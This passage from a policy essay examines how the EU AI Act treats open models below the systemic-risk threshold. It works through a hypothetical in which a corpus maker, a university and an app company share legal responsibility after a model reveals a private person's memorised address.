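The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the exemption removes a duty to keep records, not a duty to run safety tests. These rules do not require any model below the systemic-risk threshold, open or closed, to be tested for large-scale harm. Open models above the threshold lose the exemption and face the same tests as closed ones. The authorities do lose the right to request a file of test results for a smaller open model. They could read the published results for Apertus, but Ai2's announcement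 of Molmo 2 included no safety tests.

The larger problem is that the threshold measures computation, and some of the worst misuse needs little of it. Offenders have made child abuse images with early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were small by current standards. The EU has addressed this harm separately. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, from 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban is easy to apply to a website that sells such pictures, but harder to apply to someone who publishes the weights of a general image generator that other people then adapt.

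Publishing a short report of pre-release tests would answer much of the objection and take little effort. It would matter most for image generators, whose risks depend less on model size.

### When the corpus, the model and the application have different makers

Suppose a non-profit publishes an index of image URLs with captions. A university trains a vision-language model on it and releases the weights, and a company uses the model in an app that describes photographs of homes for estate agents. The app then names a private person and gives their address, which the model memorised from a caption.

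| Maker | Main duties | What it can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit (corpus) | Copyright and privacy law for its own copies and captions; no duties as a model provider | Its own index and later versions |
| University (model) | A copyright policy and training summary; copyright and privacy law for the pictures and captions it downloads | The next model |
| Company (application) | Privacy law for the app's output; telling users that they are dealing with an AI system where the Act requires it | The app, at once |

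The company can act fastest because it can filter the app's answers. The university can't easily remove the address from its existing weights. The non-profit can delete the caption. Under the GDPR, an organisation that has to erase data it made public must also take reasonable steps to inform others who process that data, but the non-profit may not know whom to inform because anyone can download the index anonymously.

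Because of the exemption, the university does not have to prepare documentation for the company, but it still has to publish the model's capabilities and limitations to qualify as open. The company can report a suspected violation through a channel that the AI Office has set up for businesses that build on other developers' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

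If the company trains the model further, it could become a model provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, this applies when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough test is whether the new training used more than a third of the computation used for the original. For the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, that would mean training on more than 6 trillion additional tokens, which few companies would do to improve an app.

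The test can miss important changes to multimodal models. The Apertus team added images and audio to its smaller text model by training it on 4 trillion more tokens, 27 per cent of the 15 trillion already used. Another organisation doing the same work would have stayed below the threshold. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant, because the threshold is only indicative. The new provider's summary would then cover only the data it had added, and readers would have to find the original model's summary for the rest. Ai2 is in a similar position with the versions of Molmo 2 that it built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.

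A developer outside the EU can also shift responsibility by clearly forbidding use of its model there. If a company puts the model into a European product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and has to summarise training data it may never have seen. It could write this summary from a published corpus, but would otherwise depend on the developer's cooperation.

In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum says that no single, clear line of responsibility is possible in AI and that application makers, model developers and governments must share responsibility. The person whose address the app revealed might therefore have to ask separately for the company to block the answer, the university to leave the caption out of its next model, and the non-profit to delete the caption from the index.
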